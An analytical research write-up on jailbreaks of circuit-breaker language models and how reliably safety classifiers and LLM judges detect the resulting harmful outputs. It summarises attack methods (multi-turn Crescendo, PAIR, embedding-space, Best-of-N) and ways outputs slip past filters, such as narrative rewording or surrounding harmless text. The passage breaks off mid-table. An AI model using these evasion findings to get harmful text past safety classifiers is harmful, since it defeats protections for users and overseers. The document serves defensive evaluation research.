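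None of these three studies tested circuit breakers. They measure how much the attack degrades the model's outputs, but a triggered breaker also degrades them. A circuit-breaker model's outputs could be degraded by both, or by neither if the attack is simple and avoids triggering the breaker. The published circuit-breaker experiments also used small models from 2023 and 2024, so the outputs they got after defeating the breaker may be less useful than those of a larger, newer model with the same defence.

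### Are broken outputs either useless or obvious?

Some harmful outputs that get past a circuit breaker are easy for a classifier to catch, since a detailed answer to a blunt request usually contains plenty of evidence. Others are useful to an attacker without being obviously harmful, which makes them harder to catch.

The multi-turn attacks are the clearest case of usable outputs. Human reviewers accepted the answers that red teamers got from the rerouted model for about half of the behaviours, so the accepted answers were presumably coherent enough to be useful. The circuit-breaker model that Bullwinkel and colleagues attacked refused their direct requests, but after a gradual conversation it wrote readable answers, including the mildly worded account of wartime history.

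Partial answers are another exception. A few accurate sentences in neutral language, followed by gibberish, might look like a malfunction. A classifier that scores the whole output, or a person who skims it, could give too much weight to the gibberish. People can miss harmful content even in much clearer text. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), an opening that sounded like a refusal misled one of two trained annotators on 2 of 80 harmful answers.

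An attack can also evade a classifier while preserving the model's abilities. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, one automated attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The attack added text to the request, which the classifier read together with the answer, so a classifier that read only the answer might have done better.

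The open question for circuit breakers is how many of the coherent answers are worded mildly enough to get past a classifier. Li and colleagues withheld the answers their red teamers obtained. Bullwinkel and colleagues published their five conversations, which would be enough for a first check but are far too few to estimate a rate.

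## Were the successful attacks already counted by a text classifier?

Most of them were. In the main studies of broken circuit breakers, researchers counted an attack as successful only if a language model read the output and judged it harmful. But the researchers gave the judge the attacker's goal, which a filter in a running service usually lacks, and their count left out any harmful output that the judge missed. The counts therefore don't show that text classifiers catch these outputs.

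### How each study counted successes

Schwinn and Geisler used HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to decide whether a response is an instance of a stated harmful behaviour. Their 100% attack success rate means the classifier labelled at least one of the 20 outputs for every request as an instance of the requested behaviour.

In the human study by Li and colleagues, people first judged each answer by the criteria that HarmBench gives its classifier, and an answer they approved counted as a success only if GPT-4o also classified it as one. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the outputs first and people reviewed those it accepted. GPT-4o therefore approved every counted success in both cases. The answers that people approved and GPT-4o rejected would be especially useful here, because some are probably harmful text that a language model failed to detect, though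 others will be reviewers' mistakes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also had a language model score their automated conversations.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* broke the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 on 52% of requests, using up to 10,000 altered versions of each. The paper reports high false-positive rates on circuit-breaker models for its judge, which was GPT-4o following HarmBench's grading instructions rather than HarmBench's own classifier. The team reviewed every flagged output by hand, which removes false successes but can't recover harmful outputs that the judge missed. To avoid stopping on false positives, the team also ignored any response of 50 words or fewer. That rule makes sense for ordinary models, but a circuit breaker that triggers late may leave a harmful fragment short enough to be ignored.

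These results show that for each request where an attack succeeded, the attacked model wrote at least one output that a language model could recognise as harmful when given the goal.

### What the judge reads and what the filter reads

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the two roles as separate functions. In slightly simplified notation, the judge is

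Judge(goal, output)

and returns 1 if the output fulfils the harmful goal. The filter is

Filter(output)

and returns 1 if the text looks harmful in itself. Some services use a filter that also reads the user's message, or Filter(prompt, output).

The missing goal matters most when the output is neutral in tone. A list of quantities, temperatures and waiting times might be a recipe for soap or for something dangerous. A judge that sees the goal only has to check whether the list matches it, while a filter has to infer what the list is for. The correct verdicts can also differ. A harmful answer to the wrong question doesn't fulfil the goal, so a judge should count the attack as a failure, but a filter should still block the answer.

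Giving the filter the prompt helps only if the prompt reveals the attacker's goal, which depends on the attack. An embedding-space attack usually leaves the harmful request in plain words, so a filter that read it would have almost the same information as the judge. In a multi-turn attack, the last message may look as harmless as the answer. The judge's verdicts therefore probably predict a filter's behavior better for embedding-space attacks than for multi-turn attacks. However, attackers who run the model themselves can leave out the filter.

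The extra information may also matter less than the notation suggests, because language models don't always use it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and specialised judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe. If judges also give little weight to the attacker's goal, their verdicts will be closer to a filter's. This is an extrapolation, because the study looked at context and definitions in general.

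### How missed outputs inflate a filter's score

Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful outputs and the judge counts 80 of them as successes. A filter flags 72 of those 80, and 5 of the 20 that the judge missed. Testing the filter only on the judge's successes would give a recall of 72/80, or 90%. The filter caught 77 of all 100, so its true recall is 77%.

The general formula is

R = a × R₁ + (1 − a) × R₀

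R is the filter's true recall, a is the share of harmful outputs that the judge accepts, R₁ is the filter's recall on those outputs, and R₀ is its recall on the harmful outputs that the judge rejects. In the example, R = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. Testing the filter on the harmful outputs that the judge accepts measures only R₁.

R₁ equals the true recall if the judge misses nothing, or if the filter does equally well on the outputs the judge catches and the ones it misses. Neither is likely, because mild wording, missing context and a garbled ending can make an output hard for one text classifier to catch, and often for another too.

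Even without knowing R₀, researchers can bound the true recall, because R₀ must lie between 0 and 1. If a is 0.8 and R₁ is 0.9, the true recall is between 72% and 92%. The range widens as the judge gets worse.

### How false successes deflate it

Judges also accept harmless outputs, and these errors add up when an evaluation judges 20 outputs for each request. If a judge wrongly accepted only 2% of harmless outputs, with independent errors, it would count about 33% of requests (1 − 0.98²⁰) as broken even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

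If a judge counts harmless outputs as successful attacks, a filter looks worse than it is, because each of those outputs it correctly passes is scored as a miss. Suppose 20 of an attack's 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the judge accepts 80% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones. It would then count 16 harmful outputs and about 20 harmless ones as successes. If the filter flags 14 of the 16 and 2 of the 20, its recall is 16/36, or 44%, on all the counted successes, but 14/16, or 88%, on the harmful ones.

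This error matters most for attacks that make many attempts and seldom succeed. It matters less for the improved embedding-space attack, which succeeded for more than half of requests with a single output and had few false successes in the manual checks. The selection error applies to both kinds of attack. The two errors bias the measured recall in opposite directions, so a filter's score on judge-approved outputs could be too high or too low, and determining which requires human labels.

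### How often judges are wrong

Recent studies report very different error rates for judges, largely because they tested the judges on different outputs. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judges with human labels on two sets of jailbreak responses. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time on the first set. The best judge breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successful.

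The second set left out refusals, so it contained more ambiguous answers. People had labelled only 73 of its 330 responses as successes. One judge was right 85.5% of the time on this set, but only 64.7% of the responses it labelled successful were real successes. When most attacks fail, a judge can be highly accurate overall even if a large share of the successes it reports are false.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested a combination of three automated evaluators, using newer models and dangerous subjects such as biology and explosives. On 600 human-labelled examples, the evaluators wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. They missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The overall rates are close to those of the invented judge above, which accepts 2% of harmless outputs and misses 20% of harmful ones. However, 400 of the examples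 came from a sample with equal numbers of outputs that the evaluators had accepted and rejected. If the evaluators rejected most outputs in the full test, their miss rate there would be higher.

Changing only an answer's style can change whether a safety classifier flags it as harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. New human labels agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the rewriting hadn't made the answers less harmful. In a separate test, the team added harmless text around the unchanged answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each of four open safety classifiers missed.

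| Classifier | Original answers | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each percentage covers 50 answers, so a difference of two points is a single answer, but the larger differences are hard to dismiss. WildGuard had the best score on the original answers but missed every harmful one when harmless text surrounded it. HarmBench's classifier withstood that change but did much worse on stories. Its miss rate also rose from 12% to 94% as the team added longer text to the end of an answer.

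Both weaknesses could affect circuit-breaker outputs. Multi-turn attacks can produce harmful answers written as narratives, like the account of wartime history that Bullwinkel and colleagues obtained. When a breaker triggers late, the output has a harmful opening followed by a long stretch of other text. That text is usually gibberish, whereas Eiras and colleagues added fluent, harmless writing, so the effect on a classifier may differ.

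Apologetic wording can also mislead language models used as judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of several sources of content was safer, and found that apologetic phrases alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A filter blocks or allows one output at a time instead of comparing sources, so the effect may differ in size for a filter.

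The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored nearly 5.3 million outputs with two common judges, HarmBench's classifier and a scorer fine-tuned for StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT's scorer consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. But the gap varied, reaching up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. The team had no human labels for these outputs, so it couldn't tell which judge was wrong.

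Beyer and colleagues re-examined OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which human labels did exist. By their reading of the published chart, o1 resisted 87.5% of attacks and Claude 78.9% when an automated judge scored the answers, but 92% and 90% when people did. Compared with the human labels, the judge overcounted successful attacks more for Claude than for o1, which produced most of the apparent difference between the models.

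### The coin-flip result

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic findings. Its corresponding author, Leo Schwinn, also attacked circuit breakers. The team collected 6,642 human labels for outputs that four open models produced under several attacks, and compared them with labels from four automated judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each model and attack, the judges did little better than chance. For direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on outputs from a larger Gemma model.

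The judges did no better than chance on a sample that left out the easy cases, so these numbers don't show how well they usually perform. The team labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT's scorer had already rated as harmful, to avoid labelling huge numbers of obvious refusals. This selection explains much of the contrast with *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, where the same HarmBench classifier did well.

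That selection makes the study relevant here, though, because a researcher who ran a filter on the published successes against circuit breakers would also be giving a second classifier only outputs that a first one had counted as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that the second classifier may be bad at separating real successes from the first one's mistakes. It doesn't show how many harmful outputs a filter would miss, because on a balanced set a classifier that flags everything and one that flags nothing both have 50% accuracy, even though the first misses none of the harmful outputs and the second misses all of them.

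The study also found that judging errors can reverse the ranking of attacks. Against the smallest Gemma model, Best-of-N seemed the most successful attack, but it became the least successful once the team multiplied each success rate by the share of accepted outputs that people considered harmful. This correction accounts for false successes but not for harmful outputs that the judge missed. The team tested no defences, but it says circuit breakers are probably a harder case because they train a model to write meaningless text, which judges may misread.

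### When do a judge and a filter make the same mistakes?

By the definition used so far, Llama Guard would be an independent classifier for outputs that HarmBench's classifier selected, but it could still make many of the same mistakes. Selection distorts the measured recall unless the errors are statistically independent, meaning that the filter is no more likely to miss a harmful output that the judge missed than one the judge caught.

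Shared training data makes this unlikely. In the extreme case, a filter trained to copy the judge would flag all 80 of the outputs that the judge accepted and none of the 20 it missed. Its apparent recall would be 100%, but its true recall would be 80%. Less direct overlap can have a similar but smaller effect. Eiras and colleagues point out that three of the four classifiers they tested were released after the public test dataset, so developers may have trained those classifiers on that dataset or on similar examples. Two classifiers can also miss the same harmful outputs because their developers started from related language models or used similar definitions of harm.

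*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers some direct evidence that judges' errors are related. It measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that all the other judges had got wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall but only 17% to 30% accurate on these outputs. If the errors had been unrelated, accuracy should have stayed roughly the same. For some harmful behaviours, the judges nearly always agreed with each other and disagreed with people, so even unanimous agreement did not guarantee a correct judgement.

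Geisler and colleagues' attack improves its prompts by rewarding outputs that a judge scores as harmful, so those outputs might be unusually easy for a similar filter to flag. But when *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they progressed, including this one, neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings of harm rose consistently, so the effect may be small.

The table applies the selection formula to measured values of the judge's recall. It assumes that a filter flags 90% of the harmful outputs that the judge accepted, and gives the range in which the filter's true recall could lie.

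| Source of the judge's recall | Judge's recall | Filter's true recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, original answers (Eiras and colleagues) | 88% | 79% to 91% |
| Three evaluators combined (*AI Security Leaderboard*) | 76% | 69% to 92% |
| HarmBench classifier, answers rewritten as stories (Eiras and colleagues) | 64% | 58% to 94% |
| HarmBench classifier, altered prompts (*Escaping Alignment*) | at most 30% | 27% to 97%, or wider |

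If the judge and filter tend to miss the same outputs, the true recall will be towards the lower end of each range. None of these judge recalls was measured on outputs from a circuit-breaker model, so the table shows how much the uncertainty could matter but not which row applies.

A better experiment would have people label outputs as harmful or harmless, including a sample of those the judge rejected. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for any new attack or defence. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) used people to decide whether a jailbreak had worked, and scored classifier defences separately. Each classifier's score was the share of harmless requests it would have to refuse to stop every successful jailbreak. A classifier that gave even one successful jailbreak a zero probability of harm would have to refuse everything, for a score of 100%. The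 team considered a classifier broken if its score exceeded 5%.

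## How often do independent classifiers flag jailbroken outputs?

The flag rate depends heavily on the attack. Meta's Llama Guard flagged at least 96% of the successful outputs from one attack on GPT-4-Turbo, but at most 26% of those from a multi-turn attack on GPT-4o. These tests used models without circuit breakers, and a limited search found no study that ran independent classifiers on the outputs of models with representation rerouting.

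### Six filters and ten attacks

Most of the evidence comes from tests that Xin and colleagues published in December 2025. They merged five existing sets of harmful prompts, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 prompts covering ten kinds of harm. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a prompt about the history of bomb technology.

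The researchers attacked GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ten attacks included PAIR and TAP, which extends PAIR by trying several rewordings of the request at once and dropping the weak ones. ReNeLLM rewords a request and places it inside a harmless-looking task, while CodeChameleon encodes it in a programming problem. The "Adaptive" attack combines a prompt template with a search for extra text that makes the model likely to comply. Crescendo was the only multi-turn attack, and they ran it only on the two GPT models.

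Three of the six filters are suited to judging a model's answer: OpenAI's moderation tool, Llama Guard and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The team asked o3 whether a text described harmful behaviour. The paper describes the original Llama Guard but links to Llama Guard 3, so it's unclear which version the team ran. The other three filters give little evidence about outputs, because PromptGuard and InjecGuard look for signs of an attack in a prompt and GradSafe can't assess answers at all.

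GPT-4, the judge, read the attacker's goal and each answer, then rated the answer from 1 to 10. Llama Guard, the moderation tool and o3 took no part in this scoring, so they count as independent classifiers. But OpenAI developed GPT-4, the moderation tool and o3, which may make their errors more alike.

### From flagged outputs to recall

For each attack, Xin and colleagues report the output detection rate, which is the share of all attempts whose outputs a filter flagged. Failed attempts lower this rate, so it differs from recall on successful attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, an attack that hides requests in layers of fiction never succeeded, so the 0% detection rates for Llama Guard, the moderation tool and o3 were correct.

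The published rates still limit what the recall could be. Let D be the output detection rate and A the attack success rate. A filter can't have flagged more successes than the total number of outputs it flagged, so its recall is at most D/A, or 100% if D is larger than A. For the minimum, suppose that as many flags as possible fell on failed attempts. Failures make up 1 − A of the attempts, so any flags beyond that number must have fallen on successes. Together these give

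max(0, D + A − 1) / A ≤ recall ≤ min(1, D / A)

With Crescendo on GPT-4-Turbo, 32 of every 100 attempts succeeded and Llama Guard flagged 14 outputs. Its recall was therefore at most 14/32, or 44%, and could have been zero, since all 14 flags could have been on the 68 failed attempts. With the Adaptive attack on the same model, 97 of every 100 attempts succeeded and Llama Guard flagged 96 outputs. Only three attempts failed, so at least 93 of the flags were on successful ones, and recall was at least 93/97, or 96%.

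The table shows the same calculation for other attacks. The published rates are rounded, so the limits could be off by a percentage point or two.

| Target and attack | Attack success rate | Llama Guard: flagged | Llama Guard: recall | o3: flagged | o3: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Crescendo | 43% | 11% | 0–26% | 39% | 0–91% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Crescendo | 32% | 14% | 0–44% | 29% | 0–91% |
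| GPT-4o, PAIR | 54% | 25% | 0–46% | 69% | 43–100% |
| GPT-4o, CodeChameleon | 71% | 85% | 79–100% | 95% | 93–100% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, ReNeLLM | 90% | 90% | 89–100% | 97% | 97–100% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Adaptive | 97% | 96% | 96–99% | 99% | 99–100% |

CodeChameleon and ReNeLLM disguise the request, but the answers were still easy to recognise. The gap was largest for CodeChameleon on GPT-4-Turbo, where the moderation tool flagged 1% of the prompts and 53% of the outputs. An output filter is most valuable against attacks that hide the attacker's purpose in the prompt but get the model to write a plain answer. Crescendo and PAIR also affect the answer, because they lead the model towards a request it will accept, and a milder request may produce a milder answer.

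All of these limits apply only to attempts that GPT-4 judged successful, so they share the selection problem of any judged sample. The paper's tables also contain mistakes. The entry for the Adaptive attack on GPT-4o gives a success rate of 0% and then mostly repeats another attack's numbers. Some of the rates for passing both the input and output checks are higher than the rates for passing the input check, which is impossible. The calculation above doesn't use those combined rates, but the errors are a reason not to rely too heavily on any single number.

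### How good is o3 on multi-turn outputs?

A ceiling of 91% is compatible with o3 catching nearly all of the successful Crescendo outputs or hardly any. Its true recall depends on how often it flagged failed attempts. If f is that share,

recall = (D − f × (1 − A)) / A

Xin and colleagues don't report f for Crescendo. One possible stand-in is the share of harmless prompts each classifier flagged, which was 14% for o3 and 6% for Llama Guard. With those values, o3's recall on Crescendo would be about 61% for GPT-4-Turbo and 72% for GPT-4o, and Llama Guard's would be 31% and 18%.

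These estimates are probably too high for o3, because it flagged far more failures in some other tests. With TAP on Llama-2-7B, 31% of attempts succeeded but o3 flagged 66% of the outputs, so it must have flagged at least half of the failures. Some of those may have been partly harmful answers that fell short of the goal, or harmful answers that GPT-4 missed. Others may have been false alarms, since even a refusal can describe harmful behaviour. If o3 flagged 30% of the failed Crescendo outputs on GPT-4-Turbo, its recall would be only 27%.

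Llama Guard certainly missed more than half of the multi-turn attacks that GPT-4 counted as successful. OpenAI's o3 may have caught most of them, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Was the multi-turn attack really detectable?

Xin and colleagues conclude that filters can detect Crescendo effectively, despite its gradual build-up. Nearly all of that detection happened at the input. For GPT-4-Turbo, Llama Guard flagged 96% of inputs, and 4% of attempts passed both the input and output checks.

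The high input rates are surprising, because the point of Crescendo is to avoid stating the goal. They also closely match the rates at which the same filters flagged the original harmful prompts, with no attack applied:

| Filter | Original harmful prompts flagged | Crescendo inputs flagged, GPT-4-Turbo | Crescendo inputs flagged, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 76% | 76% |
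| Llama Guard | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 45% | 46% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| o3 | 99% | 96% | 98% |

Five very different filters are unlikely to flag careful conversations exactly as often as blunt requests by coincidence. More likely, the text they checked stated the harmful goal plainly or was the goal itself. Xin and colleagues write that the final harmful conversation remains detectable, but this doesn't settle which text the filters checked. If it did include the goal, the input rates measure only how well the filters detect openly stated harmful requests. A real attacker wouldn't state the goal, so the service would have to rely on the output check or on a filter that tracks the whole conversation.

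This matters for circuit breakers because human attackers broke the rerouted model in about half of their attempts, mostly over several turns. The rates at which classifiers flag Crescendo outputs are the closest evidence on whether a text classifier would catch the resulting answers, and Llama Guard's rates are poor. The comparison is inexact because a person may steer the conversation differently from an automated attack, and GPT-4o writes better answers than an 8B model.

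### Are successes against resistant models harder to flag?

Xin and colleagues observe that attacks rarely succeed against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but those that succeed tend to be stealthier. If this is true, the same could apply to models with circuit breakers, since they are also more resistant to attacks.

Their evidence is that more attempts passed the filters on these models. But the pass rate includes failed attempts, which are common on resistant models. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded only 5% of the time, while 25% of attempts passed both of the moderation tool's checks. At least four-fifths of the attempts that passed were therefore failures, which aren't evidence of stealth.

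The limits on recall avoid this problem and still support the claim for PAIR and TAP. The table orders the models by how often PAIR succeeded.

| Target | PAIR success rate | Llama Guard recall, PAIR | TAP success rate | Llama Guard recall, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 74–81% | 98% | 68–70% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73% | 71–100% | 88% | 66–80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 43–90% | 98% | 80–82% |
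| GPT-4-Turbo | 56% | 0–55% | 66% | 9–61% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 0–46% | 41% | 0–51% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 0–24% | 31% | 0–48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 0–69% | 31% | 0–65% |

With TAP, the highest possible recall on each of the four more resistant models is lower than the lowest possible recall on the other three. Rounding could close the narrowest of these gaps, between Llama-3.1 and Vicuna, but not the wider ones. With PAIR, recall also tends to be lower on the more resistant models, but some of the ranges overlap. Mistral's ranges are narrow because nearly every PAIR and TAP attempt against it succeeded. It is also the only model for which Xin and colleagues separately plot detection on attempts judged successful.

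Harmless outputs that GPT-4 wrongly counts as successes lower a filter's measured recall, but they don't explain the gap between Llama-2 and Mistral. If GPT-4 wrongly accepted 5% of the harmless PAIR outputs from Llama-2 and missed no harmful ones, real successes would make up about 21% of attempts instead of 25%. Llama Guard's highest possible recall would then rise from 24% to about 29%, still far below the 74% minimum for Mistral.

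PAIR and TAP keep rewording a request until the model complies, and a resistant model is likely to comply only with milder versions. Resistant models may also comply mainly with the less dangerous requests, whose answers a filter is less likely to flag. In both cases, the missed answers might be less harmful than the ones Llama Guard caught on Mistral. The models probably didn't disguise their answers more cleverly.

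Some examples from Xin and colleagues fit this account. PAIR got GPT-4o to write conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks and about 5G and Covid-19, and these passed the moderation tool at both stages. The paper lists hate, violence, self-harm and similar categories for the tool, but not misinformation. The tool may therefore have passed these articles, however plainly worded, because they fell outside its categories. A third example was a drink recipe in which a herb's name stood for a banned ingredient, which seems unlikely to help anyone.

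I expect successful PAIR-like and multi-turn attacks on circuit breakers to follow this pattern, because they also have to find a request that the model will answer. An embedding-space attack can leave the harmful request in plain words, so its outputs are probably closer to those from the Adaptive attack, which Llama Guard nearly always flagged. Nobody has tested either prediction on a model with circuit breakers, and a breaker that triggers late would add gibberish, which none of these outputs contained.

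### What the detection costs in false positives

One of the six filters flagged everything, which gave it perfect recall. The table gives the results for the original harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
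| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard's detection rates of nearly 100% on attack prompts are therefore meaningless, although Xin and colleagues cite it as an effective filter. Their claim that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack holds up better for o3. When o3 checked both the prompt and the answer, it let through less than 10% of attempts in each test. But it wrongly flagged about 58 of the 417 harmless prompts, compared with about 25 for Llama Guard. It also took about seven seconds per sample, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard, and cost about one US cent per sample.

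Llama Guard scored 96% on plain harmful prompts, so it is generally sensitive to harmful content. Its difficulty with Crescendo is specific to what the model wrote in those conversations.

The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so ordinary users should trigger fewer false alarms. False positives were most common for topics involving physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content, often because a historical or medical question contained a word like "bomb". Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) instead used 1,000 mostly everyday requests in *GuardrailAgent*. Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of them, PromptGuard 0.6% and OpenAI's tool 2.2%.

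The large difference for PromptGuard probably has more to do with its settings than with the prompts. PromptGuard gives separate scores for jailbreaks and for injected instructions, which are commands planted in a document or web page. Xin and colleagues added the two scores, so any direct request from a user may raise the total because it looks like an instruction.

The type of violation also affects the trade-off. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of acceptable cases. On attacks that plant instructions for software agents, it flagged 54% while wrongly blocking 10%. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between the harmful content Llama Guard screens for and the rules agents break.

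Both Xin and colleagues and Chang and colleagues report false-positive rates only for prompts. A filter's false-positive rate on answers could be different, and for a circuit-breaker model it would also depend on how the filter treats gibberish.

### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) found filters much less effective. Without a filter, PAIR succeeded for 88 of 100 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B. It still succeeded for more than 50 when OpenAI's tool checked both the prompt and the answer, and also when Llama Guard 3 read the two together, so each filter stopped fewer than 38 of the 88 successful attacks. OpenAI's tool also greatly increased refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

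Yeo and colleagues used a much stronger attack than Xin and colleagues, whose PAIR attack succeeded only 16% of the time on the same model. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the attacks and allowed three rounds of 15 attempts for each request. They counted the attack as successful if GPT-4.1 gave any of the 45 attempts its highest harmfulness score.

With 45 attempts per request, an attack can succeed on most requests even if the filter catches most harmful outputs. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of getting past both the model and the filter, the attack would succeed on about half of the requests (1 − 0.985⁴⁵ ≈ 49%). Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance per attempt was probably higher, but the result doesn't show that the filters missed half of the harmful outputs.

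In testing their attack on circuit breakers, Schwinn and Geisler also counted a request as broken if any of 20 outputs was harmful. To stop such an attack, a filter would have to catch every harmful answer among the 20. If an attack produced ten harmful answers to a request and the filter had an independent 90% chance of catching each one, it would catch all ten only 35% of the time.

### Newer tests that separate outputs from prompts

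Chang and colleagues come closest to directly measuring recall on successful jailbreaks. They ran more than ten kinds of jailbreak on ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, and used a StrongREJECT scorer to identify the attacks that produced unsafe answers. They then counted how many of these each defence caught. Their own system, GuardrailAgent, compares prompts and answers with a growing collection of known attacks. AutoDefense uses several cooperating language models to check only the answers.

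| Defence | Successful attacks that passed the prompt check | Share of those caught from the answer | Caught at either stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |
| AutoDefense | no prompt check | 47.3% | 47.3% |

Llama Guard 4's low recall of 13.7% covers only attacks whose prompts it had already failed to flag. A tool that misses a prompt may well miss the answer for the same reason. Chang and colleagues don't report its results on answers to the prompts it did flag, which make up the other 59.2% of the successes. Its recall on all successful outputs could therefore be anywhere from 5.6%, if it would have flagged none of those answers, to 64.8%, if it would have flagged them all.

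AutoDefense checked every answer, so its 47.3% measures recall on attacks judged successful. This purpose-built output filter therefore missed more than half of them. However, Chang and colleagues were promoting a rival system and ran the others with default settings. They also report that, for GPT-3.5, Llama Guard 4 caught slightly fewer attacks with both checks than with the prompt check alone, which is impossible.

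Llama Guard 4's combined score alone would not have shown how little its answer check contributed. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filters on reasoning models, scores the prompt, the model's reasoning and the final answer separately, with false-positive and false-negative rates for each. Many headline results are still about prompts. For instance, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its filter caught 96% of the jailbreak prompts in one public dataset, but this is weak evidence of whether the filter would recognise the resulting answers.

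*SafeDream* (2026) points out that in a long conversation, a filter that judges each turn separately can detect an attack only after harmful content has appeared. That is too late for an early warning, but an output filter can still block the harmful answer if it checks the text before the user sees it.

A direct test on circuit-breaker models would also need reliable labels for partial and mixed answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) offers a workable scheme. Reviewers give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns the act and then gives usable instructions therefore counts as a violation. So would an answer from a circuit-breaker model that gave those instructions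 before lapsing into gibberish.

Nine people labelled 40 answers, and their agreement on the final verdict was 0.88 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed less on the separate scores for acceptance (0.54) and practical help (0.63). The project's automated judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, so they couldn't replace the human reviewers. The team labelled 859 answers in all, most with a single reviewer, which suggests that a test on a few hundred circuit-breaker outputs would be feasible.

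## What would a classifier in a deployed service need to read?

Ideally, a deployed classifier would read the whole conversation and check the answer while the model is still writing it. An answer that looks harmless alone can be harmful in light of earlier messages, and the multi-turn attacks that defeat circuit breakers can produce such answers. Anthropic moved its own classifiers toward this design between 2025 and 2026, and also added an activation probe. Probes take little compute and work well alongside text classifiers, but they are a less independent check on a circuit breaker than text classifiers are, because an attack that changes the model's internal state can defeat both the probe and the circuit breaker.

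### Four views of the same answer

Suppose an attacker wants an email that will trick a company into paying a fake invoice. The model writes a short, polite message that appears to come from a supplier and asks for payment into a new bank account.

A classifier that reads only the answer can't tell this email from a real one. Suppliers do change banks, so the classifier must either block real emails about such changes or let the fake one through. It would do better if the answer revealed its purpose, for example by describing the email as a fake.

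If the attacker openly asked for a fake invoice, the classifier can recognize the fraud by also reading the last request. In a multi-turn attack, though, the last request may just be to shorten the email.

The whole conversation might show that the user first asked how invoice fraud works and why staff fall for it. That would make the email look much more suspicious, but it wouldn't prove bad intent, because someone preparing a fraud-awareness course could have the same conversation.

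A probe reads the model's activations while the model writes the email, and those activations carry some information about the earlier conversation. The probe can therefore flag an innocently worded email if the model represents it as part of a fraud. But it will probably pass the email if the conversation has led the model to represent it as course material. The probe trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues showed a similar effect, labelling less of a harmful answer as harmful when more of the conversation came before it.

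| What the classifier reads | What it has to go on | Where it works best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | A request for payment into a new account | Plainly harmful answers, however the attacker got them | Answers that are harmful only in context |
| The last request and the answer | An open request for a fake, or just a request to shorten the email | Attacks that leave the harmful request readable | Gradual conversations |
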